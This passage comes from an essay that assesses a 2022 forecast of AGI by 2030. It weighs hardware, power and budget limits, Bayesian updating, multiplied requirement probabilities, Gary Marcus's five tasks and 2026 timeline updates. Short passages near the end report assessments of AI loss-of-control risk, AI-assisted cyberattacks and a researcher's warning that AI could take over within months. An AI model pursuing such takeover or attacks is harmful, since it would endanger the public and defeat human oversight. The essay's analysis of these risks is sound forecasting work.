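porby hardly weighed the supplies that a chip needs once it leaves the factory. Epoch estimated in January 2026 that the world had over 15 million H100-equivalents, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that they need more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice New York City's consumption. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in, because it lacked buildings with power.

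Memory is also in short supply. In a 2025 discussion of Nesov's post, one reader estimated that AI chips took only 5% to 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. AI chip production therefore had room to expand, but only as fast as suppliers could provide memory and packaging, the step that joins chips and memory into one unit. The market researcher IDC now estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of all available memory capacity, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026).

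Shortages of power and memory therefore both limit how many chips companies can install. They have raised costs and delayed projects but have not stopped the expansion. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue still grew 110% in the year to October 2026.

Nesov thinks money will run out first. The computing power of the largest training systems has been growing about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because of rising budgets. On this trend a leading system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably cannot happen unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If budgets stop growing, computing power will grow only as fast as chips improve, which is 1.4-fold a year. It would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, then take until about 2050 to grow that much again. In the comments Nesov moved the 2050 date to about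 2045 to allow for some further growth in spending.

This is a better argument for delay than a simple shortage of chips, because it explains why growth as fast as today's must end. It holds only if reasoning training disappoints and nothing else transformative turns up, which Nesov did not particularly expect but could not rule out. Another reader expected the slowdown to become obvious only in 2031 or 2032, since researchers take time to make full use of the hardware they have. If AGI has not arrived by about 2030, the years after that become less promising than the years before, so the argument mostly affects the later half of porby's forecast.

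### How far chips are from the physical limit

Over a longer period, growth depends on how much computation a chip can do per joule. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. porby compared the 350 joules that hardware of the time used for a computation with a theoretical minimum of 0.156 millijoules. The difference is a factor of about 2.2 million, or 21 doublings.

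Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the energy efficiency of brains and computers, objected that chips are already near the practical limit. Landauer's minimum applies to a bit that may change slowly and sometimes wrongly, while a fast and reliable switch needs many times more energy. Moving data along wires also takes a large part of the energy a modern chip uses. porby's 21 doublings are therefore a poor guide to what engineers can achieve with anything like present technology.

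The two turned out to disagree only slightly about the next two decades. They were asked, in effect, how likely a 100-fold gain in efficiency was within 20 years, and they answered 70% and 65%. Such a gain needs fewer than seven doublings, or about one every three years.

Hardware efficiency would matter a great deal for the 2043 forecast. A million GPT-3 units is equivalent to 300 million H100s, 20 times the world's stock in January 2026. At the efficiency of that stock, one company would need about 200 gigawatts to run them, as much as forty New York Cities use. A tenfold gain in efficiency would reduce that to 20 gigawatts, and a 100-fold gain to 2.

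## What surprise implies, and how the 2030 date stands

porby did not always expect AGI soon. Their median was about 2080 or 2090 until 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. It then moved to 2050, and by 2022 to 2030.

porby turned this history into an argument against late dates. If recent results make early AGI more likely, they should have pulled everyone's dates forward. Someone who still has a late date must therefore either have predicted those results or have started with a date that was far later still.

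### Working backwards from a late date

Bayes' rule shows how much later. A probability of 30% is the same as odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. New evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI comes early than if it comes late. Dividing someone's current odds by the same ratio gives the odds they held before the evidence.

Suppose the evidence favours AGI by 2050 five to one, and someone now gives that 30%. Their earlier odds were 0.43 ÷ 5 = 0.086, a probability of about 8%. The answer depends heavily on the ratio:

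| How strongly the evidence favours AGI by 2050 | Earlier probability, if the present one is 30% |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 30% |
| 2 to 1 | 18% |
| 5 to 1 | 8% |
| 10 to 1 | 4% |

The Future Fund's 20% for AGI by 2043 would likewise imply an earlier figure of just under 5%.

porby's evidence that people really had been surprised included forecasts about MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions from paid forecasters, when the best model solved 6.9% of the problems. They expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022, so three years of expected progress beyond the first date had arrived at once. However, Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) also reports that progress on making image classifiers resistant to deliberate trickery was slightly slower than forecast.

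In July 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote that he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. His median moved from about 2060 to about 2050, while porby's, published soon after, was 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI that year, already had a median of 2029 and thought things had gone mostly as he expected.

Most forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But Kokotajlo's median forecast slipped from 2027 to 2030 during 2025 because progress was slower than he had expected.

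### Surprise and evidence are different things

A forecaster with wide uncertainty need not find fast progress surprising. Someone in 2016 might give AGI by 2050 a 40% chance, and think rapid progress by 2022 has a 50% chance if AGI will arrive by 2050 and a 10% chance if it will not. They would then expect rapid progress with probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%, so seeing it would not surprise them much. It should still raise their probability of AGI by 2050 to 77%, because they consider rapid progress five times as likely if AGI will arrive by then.

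A result can astonish everybody and still be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, if it was equally unlikely whether AGI was near or far. porby's two options therefore leave out a third, in which someone keeps a late date for AGI because they think success at programming and competition mathematics would have come early in either case.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen defends a position of this kind in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). He writes that people who are confident about short timelines see AI performing more and more tasks and expect truly novel tasks to follow, and he asks what justifies this induction. In his view, a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search and which humans mostly lack. He argues that language models' performance is weak evidence that they can form ideas of their own, because they start from the words,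 whereas a child works out what a chair is largely alone and attaches the word afterwards.

His opponent in that discussion, Abram Demski, put the probability of runaway self-improving AI by 2029 at about 50%. Demski granted that progress might stall near human level if models only imitate human text. But developers had already changed methods twice, adding training on human ratings in 2022 and on problems with checkable answers in 2024, and each change raised the limit on what a model could learn. In the BabyLM competition, researchers had also trained transformers to roughly GPT-2's level on about as much language as a person learns from. And a lab that hits an obstacle can try again. To speed up AI research, AI needs only the human abilities that research uses.

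Some of the evidence in that exchange is now dated. Demski conceded that models asked for a new proof usually produced one with a hidden basic error. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI model in May 2026 disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

Tsvi's question about the induction still applies outside mathematics. Ryan Greenblatt describes his own tests in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering). On two large software projects, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task, it made between a few days' and just over a week's progress, mostly because it was poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them. Someone who gives more weight to the software result can reasonably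 accept a five-to-one ratio, but that ratio is much too high for someone who thinks the research result matters more.

### The outside view and a chain of ten probabilities

A forecaster who distrusts all these details can take the outside view and judge new predictions by the record of earlier ones, but porby thought that record was a poor reason to hold on to a late date. AI researchers have promised human-level machines since the 1950s, and for most of that time they were wrong. Those earlier promises came before any system could write working code, and porby argued that a rule drawn from a few loosely similar cases should give way quickly to direct evidence.

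porby also objected to splitting AGI into many requirements and multiplying their probabilities. Eight requirements at 70% each give under 6%. If they tend to succeed or fail together, the right answer could be close to 70%. A list can also omit other routes to the same result.

The best example on the other side is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, which they also wrote for the Open Philanthropy contest. They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones. The last row here combines their five possible derailments:

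| Requirement by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or depression | 38% | 0.4% |

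Conditioning each step on the earlier ones answers part of porby's objection, if forecasters can do it properly. That is hard when, for example, they have to imagine a world where fast-learning AGI has already been invented and judge how much investors would spend on chips.

Most of the disagreement comes from how AGI is defined. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. But a model could threaten humanity without robots, even if it cost far more than $25 an hour. porby also set aside worlds that stop being remotely normal, which excludes war and perhaps other derailments. If porby's AGI requires only the first two rows, the same figures give 24% by 2043. That is 60 times the headline number, but still less than half the probability that porby's median implies.

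### What would count as a hit?

Sen, the reader who archived the essay, thought it would be obvious whether the prediction had come true, and wanted forecasters held to account for any harm their mistakes caused society. Kokotajlo replied that someone who has made a wrong prediction may deserve more trust than someone who has made none. porby, who regarded testable reasoning as a service, was willing to lose a bet or have their reputation suffer, but thought that punishing public error would, at the extreme, lead to "arresting seismologists".

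In 2023, sooner than Sen expected, another commenter wondered whether to count porby's forecast as correct already. Sen said no because no existing model met the essay's own definition of AGI, and porby agreed.

By December 2026 the answer is less clear. On loss of control, the most useful public assessment is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk. METR also found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On misuse, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents in November. The centre said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not novel, and that good security practice would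 prevent nearly all of them (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop, November 2026).

These assessments suggest that AI has not passed porby's danger threshold, but they don't prove it. The threshold concerns capability, and safeguards can keep the risk from a dangerous model low. Newer models have also appeared since July.

The Future Fund's definition is easier to apply. The economy has not changed as much as Beckstead described, so AGI has not arrived by that definition.

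### Gary Marcus's five tasks

porby also suggested a more concrete indicator. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not manage at least three of five tasks by 2029. porby wrote that success at three would suggest AGI was extremely close or already present.

| Task | December 2026 |
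|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives | Probably met |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive that go beyond the literal text | Probably met |
| Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Not met |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking with a non-expert, without merely joining existing libraries | Partly met |
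| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check | Met, or very nearly |

The evidence is strongest for proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, and within a day the proof was written in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). That month OpenAI also released 722 mathematics manuscripts, about 45% of them with checkable code.

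Greenblatt's two software projects were far larger than Marcus's 10,000 lines, so length is no longer the difficulty, but at least one had bugs and missing features. In October, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. Each proof rules out only one kind of failure, so it would still be too strong to call the libraries bug-free.

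The judgement on films and novels is less certain because it depends on how reliable the answers must be. Google's *Our next-generation model: Gemini 1.5* (2024) already showed a model following the plot of a 44-minute silent film and accepting more than 700,000 words at once. Cooking is the clear failure. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a humanoid that packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz with 96% success, but a production line is much more predictable than a stranger's kitchen.

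A generous judge would count three tasks, which under porby's rule would put AGI extremely close or already here, but a strict judge might count only the proofs. porby's own argument is also a reason to distrust the rule, because tasks that seem to need general intelligence have repeatedly turned out to need less.

### How 2030 compares with current forecasts

For most of 2026, forecasts shifted to earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it for software engineering.

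A larger shift followed in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took the report to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

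The main forecasts concern different milestones:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| porby, 2022 | AI capable of threatening humanity's future | Median about 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
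| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | The leading AI company would rather lose its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020 | Median early 2031 |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | The same for the whole AI supply chain and for winning wars | Median late 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 |

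The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) polled its panel in April and May, asking them to assume that the milestone comes this century. The panel's dates are roughly two decades later than porby's. The panel gave those dates before the November report, and Todd found superforecasters to be the group furthest behind events.

Greenblatt's war-winning milestone is probably the closest to porby's meaning, although AI could become dangerous before it could run its own factories and armies. 2030 is a little early or about right compared with that milestone, but late compared with the November forecasts. Those forecasts deserve some caution, since as recently as this January Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts was January 2035, and the biggest reason for the latest change was one heavily redacted report.

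porby's argument about surprise applies to that report too, and people disagree about it in the same way. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that the report is evidence about automating AI research and nothing else. Someone who expects progress to stall afterwards, for lack of data from other fields, has no reason to change their mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected many other reactions, including the researcher Paul Christiano's warning that AI could potentially take over within 6 to 12 months, and found many sceptics as well.

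Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has effects. Hospitals and courts can take years to reorganise around a tool that already works. This is a good reason to expect a late date under the Future Fund's definition, but a much weaker one under porby's, because a model can be dangerous before institutions adopt it.

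### Scoring a median before and after its date

porby's median leaves a 50% chance that AGI comes after 2030, so its absence in December 2026 says very little. Interim predictions offer some early evidence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked their own detailed scenario this way and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. porby's hardware forecasts are similarly on course, but they measure the supplies for AGI and could all come true without it.

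Based on Beckstead's description, the Future Fund's forecast gave an estimated chance of about 8% to AGI by 2030, compared with porby's 50%. If AGI arrived in 2028, that would therefore favour porby's forecast over the Future Fund's by about six to one. It would not prove porby's reasoning right, and it would also favour Kokotajlo's old forecast, which had a median of 2027.

If 2030 passes without AGI, the evidence will favor the fund's forecast over porby's, but by less than two to one (92 to 50). If AGI then arrived in 2032, the evidence overall would favor porby's, because the fund's curve gave about 1% to any single year around then, and porby's surely gave several times more to a year so close to its median.

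AGI arriving in 2045 would be a real failure for porby's forecast. The fund's curve gave a 78% probability to dates after 2045. porby's long tail would make the failure less severe, by an amount that depends on the tail's exact shape, but a forecaster who had given those dates 10% would do much worse than the fund, which gave them nearly eight times as much probability.

A deliberate halt to AI development would make porby's forecast harder to judge. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and their dates assume no substantial slowdown. If governments stopped development in 2028 and AGI came in 2040, porby and the critics would first have to agree on whether the world had stayed remotely normal.
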